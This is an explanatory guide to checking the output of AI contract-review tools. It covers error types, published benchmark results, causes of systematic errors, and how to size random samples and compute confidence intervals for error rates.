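# Spot-checking AI contract review: how to sample the output and catch systematic errors

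## What AI contract review produces and what a spot check can measure

AI contract review uses software built on large language models (programs that learn to process language from very large amounts of text) to read contracts, extract particular clauses and flag terms that could cause trouble. Companies and law firms use it when they have more contracts than their staff can read. For example, a buyer in a merger may want to know which suppliers can end their contracts with the target company, and a procurement department may need the renewal date of every contract it has signed. In a spot check, people check some of the results. What the check can establish depends on what counts as a mistake and how the checkers chose which results to look at.

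*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which presents a public dataset of 510 contracts labelled by law students and lawyers, distinguishes two levels of contract review. "Contract analysis" means finding out whether a clause exists, what it provides and where it appears. "Counseling" means weighing what the clause implies for a particular client's business. Current products do contract analysis and, through risk ratings, attempt some counseling. A checker can usually settle whether a clause exists by reading the contract, but it is harder to decide whether the clause deserves a red flag.

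### From file to answer

The software first converts each file to plain text, using character recognition if the contract is scanned. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test of 19 language models on CUAD's contracts, gave the models every contract in full, the longest at about 300,000 characters. Other systems first search the contract and give the model only the passages that look relevant. With either method, the answer cannot include text that never reached the model.

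The next step is to find the passage that bears on a question. In CUAD, the clauses for any one of the 41 categories make up on average about 0.25% of a contract. Liu and colleagues instructed the models to return only the sentences that answer the question, or the words "no related clause" if there were none.

Commercial products usually arrange the questions in a table. Harvey's *Using Review Tables*, a July 2026 guide to a product for lawyers, describes a grid of up to 10,000 files, with a row for each file and a column for each question. Thomson Reuters' *Review documents with tabular analysis in CoCounsel Legal* describes a similar grid with the same limit, where each answer links to its source passage and the user can export everything to a spreadsheet. Each cell holds the AI's answer to one question about one contract, even if that answer is "not found".

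Many teams also want to compare clauses with their playbook, a written list of the company's standard positions and acceptable fallbacks. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* describes a comparison that marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing, and shows the contract's wording beside the company's position. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) treats such a comparison as a test of entailment, which means checking whether one text follows from another. If the template's terms follow from the contract, none of them are missing. The reverse test, whether the contract's terms follow from the template, finds additions. If a supplier keeps the company's termination clause but adds an exit fee, the clause passes the first test and fails the reverse one. A further step extracts the wording that supports the result.

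The last product is a flag. Anthropic's *Legal* page describes an add-on for in-house lawyers that gives green, yellow and red flags against the playbook and suggests changes to the wording. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a research system that also drafts revisions of unacceptable clauses and leaves edge cases to experts. Anthropic asks that licensed attorneys review all outputs, and Thomson Reuters asks for much the same in its *Buyer's guide for AI contract review and analysis solution*, which is mainly a sales document.

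### What counts as an error

A quoted clause is right if it appears in the contract and answers the question. A false extraction is an answer that the contract does not support, and a miss is a clause or risk in the contract that the AI did not report. A law-firm article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, describes a hypothetical tool that flags 47 change-of-control provisions. Three are false extractions, provisions that don't exist and that the model assembled from language in neighbouring contracts. The tool also misses two real provisions in side letters.

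Partial quotations are harder to score, and published tests score them differently. In CUAD, Hendrycks and colleagues counted a match when at least half of all the words in the AI's and lawyers' passages combined appeared in both. In ContractEval, Liu and colleagues required the AI's passage to cover the lawyers' passage in full. If a clause has 100 different words and the AI quotes 60 of them, the answer passes under the CUAD rule but fails under the ContractEval rule. If the AI instead returns a whole page of 400 different words that includes the clause, the answer fails under the CUAD rule but passes under the ContractEval rule. The ContractEval rule seems better for a contract team because the omitted words may contain an important exception. Whichever rule the team uses, it has to choose it before anyone starts checking.

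A normalised value is a date, sum or number that the software derives from the wording so that users can sort and filter the table. For example, "not less than three months' notice" becomes 3 months. The value can be wrong even when the quotation is perfect, or it can come from a sentence that a later amendment replaced. An engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body, wrote a tool to screen the contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Truthout, the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A contract can also omit part of a value. CUAD's annotators recorded a redacted date in January 2020 with the day left blank, and software that supplied a day would have produced a false extraction.

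"Not found" is correct if the contract lacks the clause and a miss otherwise. It is also the most common correct answer. In the test set that Liu and colleagues used, 70% of the contract-question pairs had no relevant clause. "Not found" is the only output with no passage to click on, so a checker has to go through the contract to confirm it.

A risk rating can be too low, which counts as a miss because a risk in the contract went unreported, or too high, which counts as a false extraction. A checker can tell which by comparing the rating with a written playbook. If the playbook accepts payment within 60 days and the contract allows 75, a green rating is too low. The Mondaq article fairly criticizes tools for giving a boilerplate notice provision the same prominence as a serious exclusivity arrangement, but nobody can count such errors until someone has written down what matters in the deal.

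Whether an extraction is correct also depends on the wording of the question. CUAD's change-of-control category includes clauses that give a right to terminate, require consent or require only notice. A notice-only clause is therefore a correct answer to CUAD's question, but it would be a false extraction if the question were about consent.

### The contracts, the answers and the list

A company might have an AI answer 25 questions about each of its 4,000 supplier contracts, which produces 100,000 answers. One question is whether the company needs the supplier's consent for a change of control, such as the sale of most of its shares. The AI reports a consent clause in 800 contracts and answers "not found" for the other 3,200. The company does not know how many of the 800 actually have the clause, or how many of the 3,200 have one that the AI missed.

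Reviews of this size are ordinary. The Mondaq article puts the files for a mid-sized acquisition at 1,500 documents, and Bloomberg Government's *Generative AI Changes the Contract Game. Not Using It Is Risky* cites a media company's project with 40,000 agreements. The VA's press secretary told ProPublica that the department was reviewing 76,000 contracts.

Before drawing a sample, the company has to decide whether the unit it checks is one answer or one contract. There are 100,000 answers in 4,000 contracts, 25 to each, and a contract counts as wrong if any of its answers is wrong. The error rate per contract can therefore be much higher than the rate per answer. If 1% of the answers, or 1,000, were wrong, the number of wrong contracts could range from 40 (1%), if every answer in those contracts were wrong, to 1,000 (25%), if each error were in a different contract.

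Amendments complicate the count. Harvey lets users group up to 25 files into one row, which then gets a single answer per question. A master agreement with six amendments takes up one row if the files are grouped and seven if they aren't. In the ungrouped table, several rows may correctly read "not found" while only one has the current notice period. In the example, a contract means the agreement together with its amendments.

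The population is everything that the conclusion has to cover. For the consent question, that is 4,000 answers, one per contract. Checkers draw the sample from a list that statisticians call the sampling frame. This is normally the exported table, which may not include the whole population. For example, a file may have failed to upload, or a side letter may still be in somebody's mailbox. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, defines sampling as a process in which every unit in the population has a chance of selection. A contract missing from the table has no chance, so it makes sense to compare the table with the company's register of contracts before drawing the sample.

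### Precision, recall, elusion and prevalence

Four rates describe how well the AI answered one question. The example below uses invented counts for most-favoured-nation clauses in 1,000 contracts. These clauses entitle a buyer to any better terms the seller gives someone else.

| | Clause present | Clause absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports a clause | 54 | 6 (false extractions) | 60 |
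| AI answers "not found" | 18 (misses) | 922 | 940 |
| Total | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of reported clauses that are correct (54 of 60, or 90%). Recall is the share of clauses present in the contracts that the AI reported (54 of 72, or 75%). The elusion rate is the share of "not found" answers that are misses (18 of 940, or 1.9%). Prevalence is the share of contracts that contain the clause (72 of 1,000, or 7.2%).

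An elusion rate below 2% here means that the AI missed a quarter of the real clauses, because the "not found" pile is so much larger than the number of clauses. In the consent example, each percentage point of elusion stands for 32 missed clauses. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since the AI in the table is right 97.6% of the time and a program that answered "not found" to everything would be right 92.8% of the time.

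The table leaves out the case where the AI quotes an irrelevant passage and misses the real clause elsewhere in the contract. This counts as both a false extraction and a miss. The miss lowers recall but does not affect the elusion rate, which covers only "not found" answers.

These measures come largely from litigation, where lawyers search huge collections for documents they must hand to the other side. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for a platform used in that work, describes elusion as the "error rate of the discard pile" and calls prevalence "richness". The same arithmetic works for contracts, but a litigation review often asks only whether each document is relevant, while the company in the example asks 25 questions about each contract. It needs a separate table for each question, because in a pooled table, good results on easy questions such as governing law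 could hide poor results on another.

Every count also depends on a reference answer, the human answer that the checker uses to judge the AI's. According to its page, Relativity calculates its statistics on the assumption that the human decisions are correct and does not test for human error.

High precision does not imply high recall, though people often assume it does. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, trace this confusion to a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents of a train-accident case until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found only 20%, while 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. These figures are for keyword search and do not predict how well a language model will review contracts. But the same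 mistake is easy to make with AI review, because reviewers see the clauses the model reported and not the ones it missed. Auditors face a similar problem. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, notes that confirming the receivables recorded in a company's books cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones.

### Scattered and systematic errors

The four rates do not depend on where the errors occur. Scattered errors have no identifiable common cause. A systematic error recurs wherever a certain feature of the contract, the question or the set-up is present. That feature may be a template. Contracts that share a template, a drafter or near-identical wording form a contract family, and a model that misreads one contract in a family may well misread the rest.

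The VA tool shows how a set-up can cause systematic errors. ProPublica found that the program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages. In longer contracts, the model could not read anything past that point, however clear the wording. The tool's engineer acknowledged errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

For the person who has to act on the table, whether the errors are scattered or systematic matters as much as the error rate. Forty misses scattered across many suppliers in 4,000 contracts are a nuisance, but if all forty belong to one supplier group, the company may have no idea of its position with that group. The remedy also differs, because somebody can fix the cause of a systematic error once and then rerun the software on the affected contracts.

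### Why teams check a part, and for what purpose

Checking everything would cost too much. Hendrycks and colleagues valued the labelling of CUAD's 9,283 pages at more than $2 million, assuming at least four readings of each page, five to ten minutes per reading and $500 an hour. CUAD's contracts average about 18 pages. If the 4,000 supplier contracts were as long, reading each page once, for five minutes, would take about 6,000 hours and cost about $3 million at the same rate. The real figure is probably lower, because CUAD's contracts come from filings with the US securities regulator and are more complicated than most. But a company that paid anything close to $3 million for checking would have little reason to buy the software.

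A partial check can have three purposes, and each calls for a different choice of answers.

To estimate a rate, the checkers draw answers at random from the whole list, or from a defined part of it, so that the estimate also covers the answers they didn't check. They estimate precision from a random sample of the 800 reported clauses, and the elusion rate from a random sample of the 3,200 answers where the AI reported no clause.

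A spot check is more likely to find failures if it targets contracts where they are likely, such as poor scans, very long files, and contracts drafted by the other side. Ang (2013), in *Audit Sampling*, describes auditors selecting large or unusual items for the same reason, and points out that the results can't be projected onto the whole population. Finding ten errors in the 50 longest contracts is useful, but it doesn't show that the error rate across all contracts is 20%.

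To correct individual answers, reviewers check the ones somebody is about to rely on, and each correction leaves the other 99,999 answers unchanged. The Mondaq article recommends that a qualified reviewer verify every finding that could affect the terms or closing of a deal, and recommends random checks of the source documents for misses as a separate task. In Harvey's *How to Edit, Verify, and Track Activity in Vault Cells*, a reviewer opens one cell and edits it or marks it as verified, and the product records who did what and when. A verified mark doesn't prove that someone checked that particular answer, because Harvey's July 2026 guide also describes how to verify many rows in one action.

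The same check can sometimes both correct errors and measure how often they occur. If reviewers go through all 800 reported clauses, they correct the false extractions and learn the exact precision. But if a team adds errors found through targeted checks to the tally from a random sample, it inflates the estimated error rate. If it repairs suspicious answers before sampling, the sample measures the accuracy of the repaired table, and the team still does not know how the software will do on the next batch.

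## Which errors the tools make and why they repeat

Published tests on contracts show roughly where a checker should expect mistakes. Among the leading models, the error rate depends more on the type of clause than on the choice of model. Most of the tests use CUAD, a set of 510 contracts, or the 102 of them reserved for testing. University researchers and independent authors ran the larger tests, while companies that sell contract software ran most of the tests on commercial products.

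### Misses and false extractions

Liu and colleagues at four US universities ranked the 19 models in ContractEval by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.644 and 0.641. They also recorded how often each model answered "no related clause" when the lawyers had marked one. GPT-4.1 did this in 7.1% of such cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1.1%, and a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, an open model, in 30.6%. A model with a low rate can still perform poorly. Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, never made this mistake but had an F1 of only 0.188, probably because it returned a passage for almost every question.

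Newer models show the same trade-off. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four models three times each on all 510 contracts, producing 249,252 answers. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of the clauses that were present and reported a clause in 19.1% of the cases where there was none. Llama 3.3 70B missed 18.0% of the clauses that were present and reported a clause in 7.7% of the cases where there was none. For GPT-5.2, both rates were about 12%.

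Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, reports a much higher rate of false extractions. Tekin, also an independent researcher, asked a model 41 questions about each of the 102 test contracts. CUAD's annotators had marked no clause in 2,938 of the 4,182 cases, and the model returned a passage anyway in 1,335 of them, or 45.4%. This rate is weak evidence about current products because Tekin tested RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and chose settings meant to catch 90% of the clauses, however many false extractions that caused. Where the model couldn't reach 90%, the settings accepted almost everything. For six clause types, it returned a passage for every contract that lacked the clause.

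Tekin's way of counting is more useful than the score. The model returned 30,464 passages, about seven per question, and some were overlapping versions of the same text. Only 20.3% matched a passage that the annotators had marked. Precision was 8.2% by CUAD's own formula, which counts a marked clause once, however many passages match it, but counts every wrong passage separately. The same output can therefore have an error rate of 45%, 80% or 92%, depending on how errors are counted. A team that works from a table with one answer per cell should ask a vendor for the rate per question, so that it can work out how many cells somebody will have to correct.

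### Errors by type of clause

In ContractEval, GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 on governing law and party names, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice period for stopping a renewal. The low scores are weaker evidence than they look because, by Tekin's count, only 13, 7 and 16 of the 102 contracts contain these clauses, respectively, and because ContractEval gave no credit for an incomplete quotation.

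A later test found nearly the opposite for renewal notices. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 26 fields in 24 lawyer-labelled contracts. Five of the six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored a perfect 1.0 on the renewal notice period. But if that term is as common in the 24 contracts as in the paper's training data, only about six of them contain it.

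The same fields were easy in both tests. In the one by Lincoln and colleagues, every model scored at least 0.97 on the parties and 0.92 on governing law. Money was much harder, with no model scoring above 0.70 on total contract value or above 0.48 on annual value, which a reader often has to work out from several figures. Lincoln and colleagues think their field definitions and matching rules explain much of the weakness.

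A model can also find the right clause and get its content wrong. Yadav and Gurugubelli used another language model to compare CUAD's version of each clause with the one a tested model had found. The checking model marked an answer wrong if, for example, an amount, date or exception differed, or if "shall" had become "may".

| Type of clause | Share of found clauses with wrong content, lowest to highest of four models |
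|---|---|
| Numbers, such as thresholds | 67–74% |
| Obligations and rights | 65–74% |
| Facts, such as governing law | 36–47% |
| Dates and periods | 29–35% |

These error rates probably overstate the errors that matter in practice. No lawyer checked the marking, and an otherwise good answer failed if it left out one minor exception. The marking scheme also affects the order of the types, because an indemnity with three exceptions can go wrong in more ways than an expiry date. Still, the order was nearly the same for all four models. The gap between the best and worst type was about 40 percentage points in each model, while the models' overall rates differed by less than six points.

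Models with the same overall error rate can make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3 32B each got the content wrong in about 52% of the clauses they found. About 21% of GPT-5.2's errors added a condition that wasn't in the contract, while about 24% of Qwen's left one out. A checker can often catch an added condition by looking for it in the quoted passage, but has to read the whole clause, and sometimes the clauses around it, to notice a missing one.

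Other defects involve two parts of a contract, or a missing term. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to plant almost 24,000 such defects in more than 7,500 altered versions of contracts from CUAD and from a set of mostly confidentiality agreements. The ten categories were five types of defect (ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural flaws and contradictions), each in one form that conflicted with the rest of the contract and another that conflicted with the law. The researchers then asked four models whether a document contained any discrepancy, and gave them the unaltered contract for comparison.

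Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about 92% of the altered CUAD contracts, but only about 49% of the documents it flagged had a planted defect. A program that answered "yes" every time would have done as well. Llama 3.3 scored between 0.52 and 0.55 in nine of the ten categories on CUAD and 0.07 in the tenth, structural flaws that conflict with the law. An average of the ten scores would look mediocre and hide the almost complete failure in that category. The test is limited because the models are now old and three language-processing specialists, not lawyers, checked a sample of the planted defects.

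### Tests of commercial products

The best-known independent comparison is the Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025. It compared four vendors' products with a group of lawyers on seven tasks, and in many cases the products matched or outperformed the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). LexisNexis withdrew a fifth product from the sections in the report, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

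Waisberg (2025), in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, points out that three of the four products missed an ordinary most-favoured-nation clause that the human lawyer and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel both found. Waisberg runs Zuva, which competes with these vendors, and a single clause can't establish an error rate. But the result suggests that different products can share a blind spot, so a team shouldn't assume a second tool will catch what the first missed.

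The other results come from vendors, and in each case the vendor's own product did best. Harvey's *Contract Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models found 65–70% of the valid deal points in an earlier test, and that Harvey's specialised software scored nearly 100% on the most valuable ones. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) ranks LegalOn first on all 21 provision types across 3,282 contract reviews, which a language model judged. Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, whose model narrowly came first in their test (0.842 against 0.820 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Their study is the most informative of the three because it gives every model's score on every field, including those where Onit's model did badly.

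### Why the same error recurs

Errors repeat within a contract family because the model gets nearly the same text and the same instructions each time. Asking the model to check its own work may not fix them. Yadav and Gurugubelli took a smaller model, Gemma 4, and had it challenge, defend and judge its own answers on 120 contracts. False extractions fell from 524 to 287, but clauses with wrong content only fell from 642 to 641. They attribute this to the model having the same biases when it challenges an answer as when it made the mistake, such as a bias toward liability caps of $5 million or $10 million.

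Some errors enter the text before the model reads it. Character recognition can turn "30 days" into "80 days" or run two columns together, and it may repeat the error in every contract that one office scanned on the same machine. CUAD consists of regulatory filings, so tests on it are weak evidence of how a tool handles poor scans.

Software that cuts a long contract into pieces can separate a clause from its exception. This could happen with RoBERTa, which could read only a few hundred words at a time. In Tekin's test, recall was 76% for the longest contracts and between 83% and 89% for the three shorter groups. The longest group had only 21 contracts, so the difference may be partly chance. Many current models can read an entire contract, as those in Onit's test did, but a product that searches for relevant passages first can still miss the exception to a clause.

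Schedules raise a similar problem. The main agreement may give the fees "as set out in Schedule 2", and if Schedule 2 is in another file, the model receives only the reference. A company that always files its price schedules separately will get the same wrong answer for every supplier. Lincoln and colleagues list schedules, exhibits, order forms and amendments among the documents that a future test should cover.

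When a contract has been amended, the model may accurately quote a clause that is no longer in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines this error in systems where a second language model checks the answers using a record of which document replaced which. If the record omits a replacement, the old document appears current. One missing entry could therefore cause several wrong answers about the same contract, and a company that never registered a whole round of amendments would have the problem in every contract in that round.

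What a clause means can depend on definitions elsewhere in the contract. The Mondaq article gives the example of a licence that seems to transfer intellectual property broadly. The transfer covers only "Developed IP", and a definition three cross-references away limits that term to improvements made in the first contract year. The article claims that AI tools rarely follow such references, but offers no measurements. If the definition comes from a supplier's template, a tool that reads only the clause will overstate the transfer in every contract based on that template.

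Unusual headings and layouts may cause errors too, for instance if a ban on working with competitors appears under "Miscellaneous". The evidence comes from a medical study, *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026), which had language models extract 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports. The best model averaged 86% but fell below 65% on a few reports. Some of these had an unusual format that set off one error after another, and others were full of negative or conditional findings. Contracts also contain many negatives and conditions, so errors will probably cluster in a similar way, but the percentages can't be applied to contracts.

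The public tests described above use English-language contracts, and CUAD's are American, so they don't measure the error rate for a German supply agreement. In German supply agreements, a right to end the contract without cause usually appears as *ordentliche Kündigung* ("ordinary termination"). A model that looks for an equivalent of the American phrase "termination for convenience" might miss it in every German contract.

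An ambiguous question produces errors wherever the ambiguity matters. CUAD's question about a cap on liability also covers time limits for bringing a claim. If a company means both but asks only "Is there a liability cap?", the model may look for a sum of money and ignore a clause that bars claims after one year. It will probably repeat that omission in contract after contract.

Finally, a change to the prompt, the model or its settings affects every answer produced afterwards. Roy Choudhury and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt reduced missed defects but increased false alarms. In ContractEval, Qwen3 8B wrongly answered "no related clause" in 24.8% of the relevant cases with its step-by-step reasoning mode off and 11.0% with it on. An overall score can hide such a change. In Onit's test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both averaged 0.769 over the 26 fields, but on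 payment terms GPT-5.4 scored 0.475 and Gemini 0.895. A company that switched from Gemini to GPT-5.4 halfway through a batch might see the same average but get far more wrong payment terms in the second half.

A team can record the features associated with these causes when it loads the contracts and runs the software. Checkers can then use those features to group the answers for sampling.

| Cause | What to record |
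|---|---|
| Poor scan | Scanned or electronic file, the office it came from, the character-recognition software's confidence score |
| Long file | Number of pages or characters, and of pieces if the software cuts the file |
| Clause in a schedule | Number of schedules the contract mentions, and whether each one is in the table |
| Amendment | Number of amendments, date of the latest, whether they share a row with the main agreement |
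| Distant definition | Template and version, number of cross-references |
| Unusual heading or layout | Who drafted the contract, whether it follows a known template |
| Other language | Language of the contract, governing law |
| Ambiguous question | Exact wording of the question and date of any change |
| New prompt, model or setting | Date of the run, model version, prompt version, settings |

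The team needs these details for every contract in the table, including those nobody will check, which rules out some obvious candidates. For example, the heading above a clause is available only where the AI found the clause, so for "not found" answers the team has to use the drafter or template instead.

### Why a benchmark average says little about one company's contracts

CUAD's test set is too small to give reliable results for most clause types. Tekin found that only nine of the 41 types have enough test contracts to measure both recall and false extractions, which he set at 30 of the 102 contracts with the clause and 30 without it. The number rises to 18 if the minimum is 20 contracts and falls to two if it is 40. Change of control isn't among the nine, since only 26 contracts contain such a clause. Three have a most-favoured-nation clause, and none has a price restriction. Even 30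 contracts leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model finds the clause in 27 of them, its recall in the test is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

A clause may also be more or less common in a benchmark's contracts than in a company's own, which changes the precision. Suppose a tool finds 88% of the consent clauses and reports a false one in 12% of the contracts without one, close to GPT-5.2's overall rates in LegalHalluLens. If half of the company's 4,000 supplier contracts have a consent clause, the tool reports 1,760 real clauses and 240 false ones, for a precision of 88%. If only a tenth have one, it reports 352 real clauses and 432 false ones, and precision falls to 45%. A buyer can learn little about this from Onit's test, which included only contracts in which a preliminary search had found at least 22 of the 26 fields.

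A benchmark also has a different mix of templates from the contracts under review. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 contracts have a consent clause, and that 160 of those use one supplier group's template, which the tool always misreads. If the tool finds 95% of the other 240 clauses, it reports 228 of the 400, so its recall on this question is 57%. The same tool could still score 95% on a benchmark without that template.

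## Estimating an error rate from a random sample

A company can estimate how often the software gets its contracts wrong by checking a random sample of the answers. The team can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but the estimate is only reliable if they draw and check the sample correctly.

### Drawing and checking the sample

The team first writes down a question with a numerical answer, such as "In what share of our 4,000 supplier contracts is the answer to the consent question wrong?", rather than the vaguer "How accurate is the tool?" It also decides what counts as wrong and which version of the table it is testing. If somebody corrects answers or reruns the software during the check, the result no longer describes any one version of the table.

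The next step is to list every answer in the population exactly once. A contract listed twice is about twice as likely to be selected.

In a simple random sample, every answer on the list has the same chance of selection, and so does every combination of answers. A computer draws the sample with a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed, software and list in the same order always produce the same sample. If the team records all of these, anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that the team didn't draw several samples and keep the best one. A spreadsheet's RAND function produces new numbers at every recalculation, so a team that sorts by it should save the numbers.

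The checkers then check every answer in the sample, including the ones that are hard to check. Replacing a barely legible scan with the next contract on the list makes the error rate look lower than it is, because the software probably struggled with that scan too. If nobody can find a better copy, the team can calculate the rate twice, counting the unresolved answers first as right and then as wrong.

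Suppose the checkers draw 300 of the 4,000 answers and find 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, or about 160 wrong answers in the table. Another sample of 300 would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the team also needs a range.

### From a count of errors to an interval

The usual model treats each check as an independent draw that turns up a wrong answer with probability p, the true error rate. The number of errors in n checks then follows the binomial distribution:

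P(exactly x errors) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x answers out of n. If the true error rate is 4% and the checkers review 300 answers, they will find 12 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 3.4. It would not be unusual for them to find as few as 7 or as many as 17.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true error rate. The method used to calculate it should produce a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 random samples.

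The simplest 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed error rate and n is the sample size. It works badly when errors are rare. If the checkers find no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the unchecked output is certain to have no errors either.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It considers every possible true rate and keeps those for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the possible rate would produce. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out the algebra, which leads to a quadratic equation. Its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

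(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 12 errors in 300 checks, the estimated error rate is (13.92 ± 6.92) / 303.84, or 2.3% to 6.9%. The table probably contains about 90 to 275 wrong answers.

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, is calculated from binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count this low or lower. Its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count this high or higher.

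| Result of the check | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 errors in 300 | 1.8% to 6.2% | 2.3% to 6.9% | 2.1% to 6.9% |
| 1 error in 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 0 errors in 150 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.5% | 0% to 2.4% |

Statisticians have long warned about the Wald interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, concluded that textbook rules about when it is safe "cannot be trusted", and recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative for small samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts. When the model was right most of the time and the sample was smaller than 50, Wald intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time often did so less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60%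 or less. The Wilson and exact intervals stayed close to 95% or above it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval as its software's default for right-or-wrong data.

A contract team can use either interval. The exact interval is slightly wider because it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

### How many answers to check

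Turning the Wald formula around gives the number of checks needed for a margin of error d:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The formula needs a guess at p, which can come from a small pilot. If the team expects an error rate of 4% and wants to know it to within 2 percentage points, it needs 369 checks. Since d is squared, halving the margin to 1 point takes about four times as many checks.

A team that has no idea of the error rate can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of 5 points, that sample is 385 checks, a number found in many sample-size calculators and review protocols. It is a poor choice when errors are rare, because if the true rate is around 2%, a margin of 5 points is too wide to distinguish an excellent table from a mediocre one. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) therefore argues for setting the margin in relation to the rate. Estimating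 a 10% error rate to within half its value, from 5% to 15%, takes about 140 checks, while doing the same for a 1% rate takes about 1,520.

Only the cases used to calculate a measure count towards its sample size, n. According to Anglin's figures, estimating a precision of about 90% to within 5 points requires checking 145 reported clauses. In the consent example, the AI reported a clause in 800 of the 4,000 contracts. The team needs 145 checks if it samples from those 800, but about 725 if it samples from all 4,000, because only one answer in five is a reported clause.

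The size of the population barely affects the calculation unless the checkers sample a substantial part of it. The chance that a random draw turns up a wrong answer is the error rate, whether the table has 4,000 rows or 4 million, so the variation in the number of wrong answers found depends on p and n. Population size matters only because the checkers don't draw the same answer twice, so each check leaves less of the table unknown. This multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population size. For 300 checks out of 4,000, the factor is 0.96. The 385 checks needed for an unlimited population fall to 383 for a table of 100,000 answers, 351 for 4,000 and 260 for 800.

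### When the checkers find no errors

A clean sample doesn't mean that the table has no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

If a random sample of n answers contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 150 error-free checks, the bound is 2%, and with 300 it is 1%. If 2% of the answers were wrong, a random sample of 150 would still contain no errors 4.8% of the time.

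*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the rule to drug trials, limits it to samples above 30. For smaller samples, the formula on the left is just as easy to use. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the multiplier also depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6, so about 460 checks with no errors are needed to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

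Software may report a higher upper bound than the rule of three does for the same data. The table above gives 2.4% as the upper end of the exact interval for 150 clean checks, because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which makes sense when the team only needs to know how high the error rate could be. A team should choose one convention before it sees the result.

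In the consent example, finding no errors in 300 of the 4,000 answers still leaves room for almost 40 wrong ones. That limit holds only if the checkers would have noticed an error. The article on drug trials recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was before relying on a zero. The same question applies here, because a checker who glances at the highlighted passage and clicks "verified" could miss an error.

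Finding 1 error in 150 checks instead of none raises the upper 95% bound from 2.0% to 3.1%. A team that had hoped to report "below 2%" may be tempted to keep checking. One error in 236 checks would support that claim if the team had planned on 236 checks from the start. But if the team stops at 150 when the sample is clean and otherwise continues to 236, it has two chances to succeed. When the true rate is exactly 2%, this raises its chance of wrongly claiming "below 2%" from 4.8% to 7.4%.

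### Single answers or whole contracts

The team can draw single answers from the 100,000 in the table, or draw contracts and check all 25 answers in each. Checking whole contracts often takes less work per answer, because a checker reading a contract to confirm one "not found" can look for the other clauses at the same time.

However, the team learns less from 25 answers from one contract than from 25 answers from different contracts. A bad scan or an unusual layout can spoil many answers at once, so a checker who finds three errors in a contract should expect more. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly errors cluster within contracts. It is 0 when an error in one answer makes errors in the same contract's other answers no more or less likely, and 1 when each contract is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

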